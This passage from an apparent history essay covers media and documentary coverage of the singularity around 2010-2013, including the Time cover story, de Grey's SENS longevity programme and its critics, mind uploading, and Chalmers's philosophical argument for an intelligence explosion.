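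One LessWrong reader complained that the national newspaper's feature combined many different ideas of what the singularity would involve, gave far too much attention to Kurzweil, and included his dubious views on nutrition. This reader thought it strengthened the impression that the singularity was a religion for geeks. Yudkowsky had complained three years earlier about the same mixing of ideas, which he called "Singularity paste". Another reader searched the feature for "Singularity Institute" and "Yudkowsky" and found neither. A third had heard that the newspaper never contacted Michael Anissimov, who handled the Institute's media relations.

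Readers disagreed about the feature. One thought it better than earlier mainstream coverage because the reporter at least treated the idea with some respect. Another pointed out that Friendly AI concerned only some people who believed in the singularity. A person who expects mind uploading long before general AI, for example, has less reason to worry about it. On that view, a reporter covering the whole movement had no duty to focus on the Institute's concern.

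The two critics in the feature did little to separate the ideas. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist, disputed Kurzweil's curve, arguing that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Andrew Orlowski, a technology journalist, said that the singularity would help only the rich. Neither objection concerned whether people could control the machines.

Singularity University was not entirely happy with the feature either. In *The New York Times explained* (2010), Salim Ismail accepted that it was accurate but called its focus narrow. He wrote that the core of the school was the effort to solve global problems such as clean water and food production, and that 80 students from 35 countries were about to start work on them. He added that the curriculum spent "significant time on the risks" of accelerating technologies. His two examples were the oil spill in the Gulf of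 Mexico and the financial crisis, and he did not mention machines that people might fail to control.

### Time's cover story, 2011

Eight months later the singularity was on the cover of Time, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The contents page of Time's Asian edition lists the same cover above stories about China's internet and the uprising in Egypt. Reason's science writer recalled in *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* that he saw the cover in the San Juan airport in Puerto Rico, and joked that any topic on the cover of Time must be mainstream. He also noted that most of Time's article was about Kurzweil and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey.

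Lev Grossman's article in Time (2011) is the clearest popular explanation of the singularity from these years. It opens with Kurzweil at 17, on a television game show, playing a piano piece composed by a computer he had built. Grossman then moves in short steps from faster computers to machines that take over their own development and work without breaks.

Grossman told readers to treat the singularity as "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth" and to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex". He described the curve behind Kurzweil's dates. He also covered Good's and Vinge's ideas, but mostly as stages in the history of one theory. He did notice one conflict between Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas. Vinge held that nobody can know what lies beyond the singularity, yet Kurzweil was "teeming with theories" about it. Grossman took this as a sign of Kurzweil's energy and did not pursue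 the conflict.

He gave life extension more than six times as much space as the possibility that AI will turn out to be dangerous. Six paragraphs in a row, about 700 words, are on life extension. They cover how the tips of chromosomes wear down with age, an experiment in which mice got younger, de Grey's comparison of the body to a vintage car, and Kurzweil's 200 daily pills and supplements. The danger of AI gets about 110 words, in one paragraph of four sentences and a single sentence much earlier. If the next paragraph, on banning dangerous technologies, also counts as coverage of risk, the ratio falls to about three and a half to one. But the 700 words leave out later passages in which people die only if they choose to and Kurzweil hopes to bring his dead father back to life.

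Within those 110 words, Grossman stated the danger strongly. He called introducing a superior life form into one's own biosphere "a basic Darwinian error", and said one of the Institute's goals was to make sure AI is friendly. But he presented the problem as competition between species, and wrote that nobody knew what an advanced AI "would choose to do". The Institute thought designers could influence that choice if they solved some hard technical problems before building the machine. Grossman named Peter Thiel as one of the Institute's advisers but did not mention Yudkowsky, who had spent a decade on those problems.

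He also printed Good's famous passage but, like Kurzweil in 2005, left out the condition that the machine be docile. The condition would have added only one line and was the shortest available statement of the Institute's case.

Grossman reported Kurzweil's view that enforcing a ban on the research would take "a totalitarian system", and that even this would only drive the work underground, away from the responsible scientists who were supposed to build the defences. He quoted nobody who disagreed. Thiel made an argument similar to Kurzweil's in his lectures fourteen years later.

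Time's cover headline was also a poor summary of the article. Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a calculation about computing power, and the article gives no year in which ageing ends. Kurzweil hoped to live until superintelligent machines could solve that problem. He told Grossman that audiences resisted life extension, which Time had put on its cover, more than his growth curves. Some people, he said, could accept machines more intelligent than themselves but not a much longer life.

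### Horgan's attack and Kurzweil's answers

John Horgan had written for the IEEE Spectrum report and debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, which he remembered as "a revival meeting for the faithful". In *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post published soon after the New York Times feature, he called the feature an "enormous puff piece" about a cult. He wrote that the reporter had implied the singularity deserved serious attention because accomplished people believed in it. Horgan knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible to him. Much of the coverage did rely on accomplished people. Grossman, for example, cited Bill Gates's opinion, Larry Page's visit to Singularity University and Kurzweil's 19 honorary doctorates.

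Horgan's main scientific objection was to Kurzweil's claim that the brain is far simpler than it looks. Kurzweil argued that the genome contains the brain's design, that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that engineers can handle a design of that size. Horgan answered that for ten or twenty years neuroscientists and geneticists had mostly discovered deeper layers of complexity. He cited Times reporters, who had written that same season that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in the search for the causes of common diseases, ten years after the first draft of the human genome.

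His evidence came from medicine, not brain research, but it bears on the weak step in Kurzweil's argument. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and biologists had had the instructions for a decade without being able to tell what they do just by reading them.

Kurzweil gave Time his standard answer to critics of this kind. He said they accuse him of underestimating the complexity of the brain when they are the ones "underestimating the power of exponential growth". He challenged biologists to name any mechanism in the brain that software could not model or at least match. This is a fair reply to critics like Dennis Bray, the one dissenting scientist Grossman quoted, if they mean that silicon can never do what cells do. It is a weaker reply to Horgan, who was talking about how long it takes to understand the brain. Faster computers help researchers run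 a model of the brain, but researchers still have to work out what the model should contain.

Both men assumed that reaching human-level AI would require studying the brain. The capable systems of the 2020s instead came from training very large networks on data, without first reverse-engineering a brain. The dispute therefore mattered less for AI than either man supposed, but it still matters for uploading, which requires copying a particular brain.

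After a screening in New York in early 2011, someone asked Kurzweil what he had got wrong. He replied that he had written a 150-page review of his predictions and found about 86% of them correct. Pressed for an error, he mentioned self-driving cars, which he had expected to be common by then, but immediately added that Google's test cars had already covered more than 225,000 kilometres. John Rennie, who recounts the exchange in Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, had checked the predictions himself and reached a much less favourable result. He concluded that Kurzweil regards his errors as predictions that have not yet come true. Driverless taxis did later arrive, so Kurzweil was right about where the technology was heading. But the most distinctive part of his singularity claim is its specific date, and he gives that up if he doesn't count late predictions as errors.

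Horgan ended by wondering whether Kurzweil still believed any of it or was just selling books, lectures, supplements, courses and films. He had no evidence for this, and Kurzweil's forecasts could be accurate even if it were true. P. Z. Myers, a biologist quoted in Newsweek's 2009 profile *I, Robot*, was as harsh about the ideas, which he called "New Age spiritualism". Both critics attacked immortality and the religious tone because the articles had presented those, and neither discussed dangerous AI. The Institute shared a name with what they were attacking.

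Some enthusiasts made the comparison with religion easy. In the LessWrong discussion of the Times feature, one reader linked to a Facebook group that listed de Grey as an administrator. The group asked its members to send out "singularity messages" on the first day of every month at 20:45, for the year 2045. It gave them a sample message that promised a "nanobot revolution" and a "technological utopia", and braver members could approach strangers in the street. The reader who found the group wanted people to treat the singularity as a difficult research problem instead of a prophecy. Another replied that missionaries behave like this because they are sure they are right. This second reader thought the campaign might make sense for somebody who was equally sure and believed public awareness would make the event safer, but doubted that the messages did any good.

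### Four documentaries

Four films about the singularity came out between 2009 and 2012, and Kurzweil appeared in all of them. A film could spend 80 or 90 minutes on the subject, and viewers could watch the speakers explain their ideas.

| Film | Made by | Kurzweil's part | How people could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendent Man* | Barry and Felicia Ptolemy | Subject; licensed his book and toured with the film | Festivals from 2009; tour, iTunes, cable and DVD in 2011 |
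| *The Singularity Is Near* | Kurzweil and others | Co-director and presenter | Planned for summer 2008, released about 2011 |
| *Plug & Pray* | Jens Schanze and Judith Malek-Mahdavi | One of several scientists | DVD in Germany and, for institutions, in the US |
| *The Singularity* | Doug Wolens | One of more than 20 experts | iTunes and DVD from late 2012, some cinemas in 2013 |

Barry Ptolemy decided to make *Transcendent Man* in 2006, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man*, his producer, Felicia Ptolemy, writes that private investors funded the film and Kurzweil licensed the rights to his book. The crew followed him for two years through more than 25 cities and interviewed over 70 other people. Horgan called the result a "vanity documentary" that Kurzweil had made. But by Felicia Ptolemy's account, Kurzweil had no creative input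 and first saw the film two weeks before its premiere at the Tribeca Film Festival in 2009, too late to change anything. Horgan's description would have better suited the film version of *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil did help make.

The film was independent but uncritical. Rennie found it clever and entertaining but "too starstruck and reverent". The director included several doubters, among them the writer Kevin Kelly, who called Kurzweil a modern-day prophet but said he was wrong. But he never showed anyone arguing with Kurzweil face to face, so viewers could not judge who had the better case. Rennie noted that the film did not challenge, for example, Kurzweil's claim that biological evolution speeds up exponentially, which many biologists consider nonsense, or the selective reading of research behind his supplements. Kurzweil planned to re-create his father from DNA, old papers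 and other people's memories, and Rennie was most frustrated that the director never asked why he would accept such a copy as his father.

Reason's *Briefly Noted* said the film had too much about why Kurzweil believes in the singularity and too little about how the technology would work. MIT Technology Review's *Transcendent Man* called the documentary brilliant, but the reviewer had attended the screening as a guest of Kurzweil's son.

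*Transcendent Man* covered the dangers more than the magazines had. In the film, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, thought that humans might end up subservient to machines. Neither man explained, as the Institute tried to, how a machine without any hostility could do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal well.

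Kurzweil co-directed *The Singularity Is Near*. About half of the film is interviews with people such as Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, Eric Drexler, who devised the concept of nanotechnology, and Richard A. Clarke, a former counter-terrorism official. The other half is science fiction in which Ramona, an AI played by Pauley Perrette, goes to court to be recognized as a living person. The plot is about whether people will treat a machine fairly, the reverse of the Institute's concern with how the machine will treat people. Zorpette noted that the producers advertised the film as "a true story about the future" without apparent irony.

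The German film *Plug & Pray* has the strongest opponent, Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the conversation program Eliza and spent much of his later life warning people not to put too much faith in computers. German Documentaries' *PLUG & PRAY* describes him as resisting "the limitless faith in the redemptive powers of technology", with Kurzweil and the robot designer Hiroshi Ishiguro on the other side. Weizenbaum was also uneasy about military money. American and German armed forces were investing heavily in robots and aimed to field combat machines and drones widely by 2030. This danger differs from the one the Institute feared because it comes from machines that do what their owners want.

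C. Cassady, in *Plug and Pray*, recommended the film to libraries as a pensive work, more about ideas than technical history. A reviewer for the German weekly Jungle World was less satisfied, and thought Schanze's criticism was so sweeping that the researchers could look good by making small, reasonable points. For example, Kurzweil is right when he says in the film that people have always gone beyond their natural limits.

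Doug Wolens took the longest to make his film. He told io9, in *Will we survive our technology?*, that he came across the singularity in 2000, when he read three lines by Kurzweil in a business magazine on a flight to New York. He went straight from the airport to a bookshop and bought *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Colleagues in film laughed at the subject, and he got no grants, so he paid for the film himself, used consumer cameras and did most of the interviews near his home in the San Francisco Bay Area.

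He started as an enthusiast, but the interviews changed his mind. He began asking how smarter machines would treat their makers, whether only the rich would get to improve their minds, and what would happen if the technology went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. He came to prefer Vinge's sense of the word. His cast included Yudkowsky, Peter Norvig, David Chalmers, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the former US defence secretary Leon Panetta and Zorpette, and he left viewers to decide who was right. He told Nikki Olson (2013), in *The Singularity*, that everyone in the world should eventually come to terms with these ideas.

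The environmental writer Bill McKibben impressed the critics most. Video Librarian's reviewer, in *The Singularity*, called him "the true anti-Kurzweil" because he saw transhumanists as immature and driven by an obsessive fear of death. A critic for the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail also found him the most compelling speaker. So even in the film with the widest range of views, reviewers were most interested in the debate over whether people should want to live forever.

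### How large the audience was

The best figures are for *Transcendent Man*, but they all come from Felicia Ptolemy, who had reason to present the release as a success. Distributors had liked the film in 2009 but would not buy it during the financial crisis. In February 2011 the Ptolemys began renting halls and cinemas in American cities and London to show it. The New York screening was in the Time-Life Building about a week before Time's cover story, in which Grossman mentioned the film. Kurzweil may have had no say in the film's content, but he did a great deal to promote it. He spoke and took questions at each event, and he and Barry Ptolemy gave interviews to CNN, Fox News and several late-night comedy shows.

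In its first week the film reached the top 20 of all films on iTunes, and it was the second most popular documentary there for 13 weeks. More than 100,000 people rated it on Netflix within 90 days. That August a live discussion about the film was broadcast to over 500 cinemas. The guests included the inventor Dean Kamen, and Al Gore and Elon Musk also appeared.

The Netflix figure is the most useful, because it counts people. It is about 15 times the total attendance at all seven Summits, and many viewers never rate what they watch. The other numbers are harder to interpret:

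- An iTunes ranking depends on what else is selling that week and gives no number of buyers.
- The 500 cinemas are places, not tickets. At 50 people each they would have held 25,000, but Ptolemy gives no attendance.
- A 30-second trailer for the live event made "over 40 million impressions" on 15,000 screens in four weeks. That is about 95 people per screen per day, who had paid to see some other film.
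- DVD sales on Amazon rose by 800% on the day of the live event. A rise from 10 copies to 90 would fit that description.

Wolens's film had a smaller release. Its largest cinema venue was the 1,400-seat Castro Theatre in San Francisco. The American DVD of *Plug & Pray* cost $295, including public screening rights, so its buyers were mainly colleges and libraries. A single copy might have been shown to a whole course of students or never watched.

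Magazine circulation figures count copies, and many buyers skip the cover story. Many more people must have seen Time's headline than read Grossman's paragraph about risk, which comes late in a long article. Someone who only glanced at the cover would have learned that the singularity had to do with living forever and was due in 2045.

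## How longer life became the main public promise

Time magazine put immortality on its cover in 2011 because the singularity's best-known promoters were promising something close to it. They reasoned that intelligence can solve medical problems, so machines far more intelligent than people should be able to stop ageing. People alive today would only have to live until those machines arrived. Ray Kurzweil was born in February 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, so living long enough was a practical concern for him.

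The public heard about three routes to a much longer life. Kurzweil's began with diet and pills and would later use microscopic robots. Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist at Cambridge who had taught himself biology, wanted to repair the damage that ageing does to cells. Others hoped to copy their minds into computers and do without the body.

### Kurzweil's three bridges

Kurzweil wrote his plan with Terry Grossman, a doctor who practises alternative medicine. Their book *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004) describes three bridges. Diet, exercise and supplements are meant to keep the reader alive until biotechnology can change how genes behave, and biotechnology is meant to keep the reader alive until AI and nanotechnology can rebuild the body cell by cell. In their next book, *Transcend*, the reader tries to last 20 years, then uses whatever technology exists by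 then to last another 20, and so on.

The science writer Carl Zimmer attended the 2009 Singularity Summit as a sceptic. His Playboy article, *Can You Live Forever?*, compared these promises with the advice that came with them. Much of the advice in *Transcend* was ordinary, such as exercising and losing weight, and the book included 66 pages of recipes. The claims for supplements were weaker. Kurzweil and Grossman recommended 500 milligrams of vitamin C a day and said it had value against cancer, citing a small study of precancerous cells in culture dishes. Harvard researchers had tested that dose in a trial of 7,627 women, half of whom took vitamin C and half a placebo, and found no overall benefit against cancer after about ten years. Kurzweil and Grossman also sold supplements under their own names, so they had a financial interest in the first bridge.

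The second bridge was already behind the schedule Kurzweil had set in 1999, when he predicted that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009. Heart disease killed 829,072 Americans in 2006, and Zimmer credits most of the long fall in its death rate to simple measures such as getting people to stop smoking. Zimmer concluded that scientific understanding doesn't keep pace with technical power. Swine flu was spreading through New York while Kurzweil showed his audience there graphs of DNA sequencing. One American project had sequenced 4,087 flu viruses by then, but New Yorkers could do little except wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

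Delays matter more for Kurzweil's forecasts about longer life than for his others, such as driverless cars, because a treatment that arrives ten years late cannot help people who died waiting for it.

### De Grey's seven repairs

De Grey earned his living as computer support for a genetics research group. In July 2000 he decided that ageing amounts to a fairly short list of changes in cells and molecules, and that engineers could repair each one without fully understanding how it comes about. He called the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005), a profile by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, gives the list:

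| Damage | Example of its effects | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cells | Weaker heart and brain | Growth factors, or stem cells engineered to replace the lost types |
| Unwanted cells | Diabetes, worn joints | Make the immune system attack them, or make them destroy themselves |
| Mutations in chromosomes | Cancer | Replace stem cells every ten years or so with ones that lack a gene cancers need |
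| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Faulty energy supply | Copy their 13 genes into the better-protected cell nucleus |
| Junk inside cells | Hardened arteries | Add genes from soil bacteria that can digest it |
| Junk outside cells | The protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease | A vaccine that prompts immune cells to eat it |
| Cross-links between proteins | Stiff arteries, high blood pressure | Chemicals that break the links |

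De Grey thought the list of seven kinds of damage was complete because researchers had found no new kind in about 20 years. Nuland replied that nobody had come close to solving even one of the seven, and that some of the repairs were little more than slogans.

None of the repairs requires a superhuman machine, so de Grey could be right even if Kurzweil was wrong about AI. But both men planned on successive rounds of treatment rather than a single cure, with each round keeping people alive long enough to receive the next.

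### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the pace of medical progress at which people's remaining life expectancy stops falling as they age. Suppose a woman of 60 can expect to live 25 more years. Each year she lives reduces that by roughly one year, and medical progress adds some time back.

| Years added by medicine per calendar year | Remaining at 60 | Remaining at 70 | Remaining at 80 |
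|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 27 | 29 |

At anything above 1.0, she has more time ahead of her at 80 than she had at 60.

De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, worked with death rates instead. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by about 10% a year, the two effects cancel out. Without medical progress, a man whose risk of dying at 70 is 2% a year would face a risk of about 13.5% at 90. If the risk at every age fell by 2% a year, his risk at 90 would be about 9%. If it fell by 10% a year, his risk at 90 would be 1.6%, slightly lower than at 70.

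This alone does not produce lives of a thousand years. At a constant 2% risk of death a year, half of any group dies within about 34 years. A 70-year-old would need an average risk of roughly 1 in 1,300 a year to have an even chance of reaching 1,000, so the improvements would have to continue for a very long time.

De Grey expected life-extending treatments to come in steps. The first would extend healthy life by 30%, giving patients about 20 more years, and by then researchers would have treatments that added another 30%. People slightly too old for the first round would die not much later than their parents did, while slightly younger people might never become frail. He thought the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. This made the promise urgent, since a short delay in research could leave a reader too old to benefit.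 The plan's weak point was that doctors would have to keep repairing kinds of decay that nobody had yet lived long enough to suffer. De Grey assumed that intense research would find them in time.

His forecast for mice was easier to check. He thought scientists with $100 million a year had a high probability of tripling the remaining life of middle-aged mice within ten years. A mouse from a strain that lives for three years, treated from age two, would then live to five. No laboratory had done this by 2014, but he had not received the $100 million a year that the forecast assumed.

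De Grey wrote that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. Press reports tended to leave out the longer estimate. Live Science, for example, reported him as claiming that the harmful effects of ageing would end within 25 years. De Grey himself encouraged bold readings. At the 2009 Summit he compared the singularity with the "Methuselarity", his name for the moment when medicine reaches escape velocity. He also liked to say that the first person to live to 1,000 was probably already alive.

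### Copying the mind

At the same Summit, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg explained how to copy a brain. Scientists would scan it, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. He thought the scan would need to show details a few nanometres wide. Zimmer compared this with work at Texas A&M, where researchers had imaged a piece of mouse brain the size of a grain of rice at a resolution of 160 nanometres. Going from 160 to five nanometres means recording about 33,000 times as many points in the same volume. The Texas method also destroyed the tissue, because technicians had to harden it in plastic and shave it away in layers.

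Building the model was a second obstacle. Swedish researchers had simulated 22 million neurons. Zimmer wrote that a human brain has several hundred times more, but his own figure of 100 billion makes it about 4,500 times more. Sandberg still expected whole-brain emulations within a few decades. He thought an emulation would probably have a mind, admitted he had no evidence, and wanted to test the idea. Randal Koene then gave the audience a reason to want this, saying, "We must free the mind."

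Zimmer telephoned Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University who had built a working model of the connections between 1,000 brain regions. "This is not going to happen," Sporns said of uploading a person. He expected brain models to improve and to teach engineers how to arrange thinking networks, which would eventually help them build robots with humanlike minds. An engineer can learn a general principle from a rough model, but a rough model of a particular person would be a different person, or not a person at all. David Chalmers raised the question of identity with the same audience.

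The most elaborate public promise of uploading came from Moscow. Dmitry Itskov, who had reportedly made £1 billion from an internet news company, founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011, the month of Time's cover. He borrowed Kurzweil's year and set four deadlines:

- By 2020, people would control a robot body with their thoughts.
- By 2025, surgeons would move the brain of a dying person into such a body.
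- By 2035, engineers would transfer the personality into an artificial brain.
- By 2045, the body would be a hologram.

Kurzweil spoke at Itskov's congress in New York in June 2013. Researchers have since enabled paralysed people to move robotic arms through brain implants, which is a small part of the first goal. The deadline for the second goal passed without anyone attempting it on a person.

### The biologists' objections

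Many of de Grey's critics were themselves trying to slow ageing. In November 2005, 28 scientists, including the leading ageing researchers Leonard Guarente, Tom Kirkwood and Linda Partridge, published a joint statement, *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). According to Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*, they said that scientific knowledge did not support de Grey's agenda at all and that he was seriously harming their field by promoting it.

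S. Jay Olshansky also signed. He had told Nuland for the February profile that he was "a big fan of Aubrey" and loved debating him, but rejected his conclusions. A scientist can enjoy arguing with a provocative outsider and still worry when newspapers treat the outsider as the voice of the field. De Grey wrote in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) that colleagues saw his programme as a danger to biogerontology's respectability.

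De Grey answered his critics in debate and in print. He debated Huber Warner, the statement's lead author, at the Gerontological Society of America. In a printed exchange, he thanked Warner for a measured critique but said its conclusion rested on errors of fact and logic (de Grey, 2006, *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try*). He was less polite to MIT Technology Review, whose editorials had accompanied Nuland's profile. In *Aubrey de Grey Responds*, he wrote that the editors had accepted Nuland's pessimism "as uncritically as a child buys an ice cream".

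The magazine then organized a contest in which it and the Methuselah Foundation, a charity de Grey had co-founded, offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Five teams entered and three met the terms. The five judges included Craig Venter, who had led a private effort to sequence the human genome, and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. In July 2006 they ruled that nobody had won. Myhrvold wrote that SENS was a collection of mostly untested hypotheses that some people might find intriguing and others could doubt. Venter added that its supporters had not made a compelling case for it.

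The magazine still gave $10,000 to Preston Estep's team, which the judges found the most eloquent. The Methuselah Foundation, which paid nothing, called the award "an expensive and rather desperate-looking smokescreen". De Grey treated the verdict as a victory. In the Fight Aging! newsletter item *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, he suggested that his colleagues had been unwise to be so outspoken.

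His victory meant less than it seemed to, because the rules required critics to prove that his plan couldn't work. That is hard to prove about an untried plan, even when there is no evidence that it will work. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complained about this rule and about the panel, which included no specialist in ageing. He also gave an example that he thought any careful reader could check. De Grey held that mutations in chromosomes, and changes in the chemical marks that switch genes on and off, matter to ageing only through cancer. He had cited a mouse study as a sign that the chemical changes build up more slowly with age. Estep replied that the slowdown appeared only in mice with a genetic abnormality, and that in normal mice the damage kept increasing at every age measured. If Estep was right and the damage matters, people would still age even if everything on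 de Grey's list were repaired.

A recent mathematical model supports the general point. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* estimates how long people would live if medicine removed every cause of ageing except the mutations that accumulate in body cells. The median lifespan in the model is 146 to 194 years, about twice today's 79 and far short of 1,000. But the model assumes no tissue transplants and no slowing of the mutations. De Grey's proposal to replace stem cells regularly might avoid the limit in some organs, if it could be done.

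He did better on one of his seven items, removing senescent cells, which stop dividing and then do harm. Drugs that kill these cells are now a serious line of research. *Cellular Senescence*, a scientific review, notes that many people dismiss SENS as science fiction but counts these drugs among the most promising approaches to a longer life.

### Patrons, and what the promise cost

In September 2006, two months after the contest, Peter Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, most of it on condition that others gave too. He gave the Singularity Institute $125,000 the following year. In *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025) connect de Grey's success with such donors to the way he spoke. De Grey compared the body to a car that lasts as long as its owner keeps replacing the parts, and research on ageing to a war. When the evidence for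 a treatment was thin, SENS advocates usually blamed a shortage of money, an explanation attractive to rich donors.

Google brought far more money to the subject in 2013, when Larry Page funded Calico, a company that studies the biology of ageing. Its chief executive was Arthur Levinson, who had run the biotechnology company Genentech. Time's cover that year read "Can Google Solve Death?" Kurzweil had joined Google the previous December, but he worked on language software there. Page's investment shows that he thought ageing worth attacking, but it isn't evidence that Calico's scientists expected a singularity.

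The promise of longer life brought the singularity idea two Time covers and at least one donor who gave far more to ageing research than to AI. It also made comparisons with religion hard to avoid. In a 2009 essay that Zimmer quotes, John Horgan called the movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". None of the researchers Zimmer visited after the Summit took Kurzweil's own vision seriously, and some scientists thought it gave false hope to sick people.

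Zimmer was more critical of immortality than of AI. His article ends with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had doubted the Summit's timetable for humanlike machines. But Marcus still expected machines to become smarter than people, feared they might then expand their own intelligence, and wanted society to start planning. Readers drawn to the article by eternal life therefore also read the Singularity Institute's argument, made by someone who did not work there.

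For people mainly worried about AI, though, ageing was at best the second priority. *Why SENS makes sense*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, makes the case for donating to de Grey's programme but ranks ageing research second or third, after reducing existential risk. This order fits the Institute's view of AI, since a safe superintelligence could presumably cure ageing, while an unsafe one would kill the people ageing research is meant to help.

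### Where the promise stands in 2026

Longevity research has since attracted large investments, mostly for methods other than de Grey's. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes Altos Labs, which started in 2022 with $3 billion, three times what de Grey had requested for his entire ten-year mouse project. Sam Altman of OpenAI has invested in a similar company, Retro Biosciences. Much of the excitement is about cellular reprogramming, which uses proteins active in embryos to return old cells to a younger state.

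In April 2026 a doctor in Glendale, California, injected such a treatment into the left eye of the first patient in a trial, a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. The trial will eventually include 12 glaucoma patients and may take five years. At this stage it tests only whether the injection is safe. The biologist David Sinclair, who helped to invent the treatment, hopes it will be a first step towards reversing ageing altogether. In 2004 de Grey opened *Escape Velocity* by criticizing Sinclair for saying that medicine could lengthen human life only modestly, by perhaps 30%.

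Most of the other evidence still comes from animals. In the interview *Eric Topol, MD, Discusses Longevity, AI, and Evidence-Based Medicine*, the cardiologist praised the companies slowing ageing in mice and rats and called the sellers of anti-ageing supplements "predators". Testing is also slow, because a trial that measures lifespan has to wait for its participants to die. *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives* (Afshar, 2026) describes a study that could eventually shorten the wait. Researchers gave male mice either one of four life-extending drugs or a restricted diet. After eight months, they found chemical traces of the treatments in the mice's tissues, before any difference in survival had appeared. Independent experts told Afshar that dramatically longer human lives were not coming soon.

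De Grey's SENS Research Foundation merged with another longevity charity in October 2024 to form the Lifespan Research Institute. He now runs the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024 and expects the most diligent people to reach escape velocity around 2030. He turned 78 in February 2026. In case he dies before reaching escape velocity, he has arranged for Alcor, a cryonics company, to store him in liquid nitrogen until someone can revive him. De Grey had signed up with the same company by 2005.

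## How academic philosophers took up the singularity after 2010

Biologists mostly rejected the promise of much longer life, but philosophers were more receptive to the idea of an intelligence explosion, largely because of David Chalmers, who did more than anyone else to bring this about. He was already well known for naming the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all. After speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he wrote a long article on the intelligence explosion, and the Journal of Consciousness Studies then published 26 commentaries on it.

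Chalmers already knew the idea when the Summit's invitation spurred him to work on it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) recalls thinking that he had invented it as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s, though he later decided that others had probably influenced him. He argued for the possibility on Australian television in 1996, in a discussion that included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and came across the word "singularity" on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website a year later. After the Summit he tried out his material in talks in Delhi, at the West Point military academy and in Oxford. The Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) announced the Oxford talk for 10 May.

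*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) runs to 59 pages and uses "singularity" in I. J. Good's sense. Chalmers suggested that academics had neglected the subject because it sounded so speculative. Apart from exceptions such as two symposia that Hofstadter organized in 1999 and 2000, most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's events. Chalmers presented the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

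### The argument and its premises

Chalmers defined three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: people will build AI within centuries.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
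3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

If all three are true, there will be superintelligence within a few centuries. This forecast is much looser than Kurzweil's. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software, so he did not trust dates calculated from hardware prices.

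Each premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, which could be a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a loss of interest or a ban. A lack of that ability is not a defeater, so the argument fails if machines cannot design better machines. Some people who heard the argument complained that it amounted to "this will happen unless something prevents it", but the definition covers only things that block an existing ability.

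Chalmers thought the most likely "defeater", or obstacle to a singularity, was a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the research. The international halt that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for in 2025 would be such a decision. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to stop the research, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

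Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods cannot go beyond the human level. Chalmers pointed out that ordinary reproduction makes intelligent beings, but improving the process would not make our babies geniuses. A perfect copy of a brain is also no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers doubted that anyone would write an intelligent program by hand and thought learning or artificial evolution more promising,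 which was a good guess about the systems of the 2020s.

### The proportionality thesis

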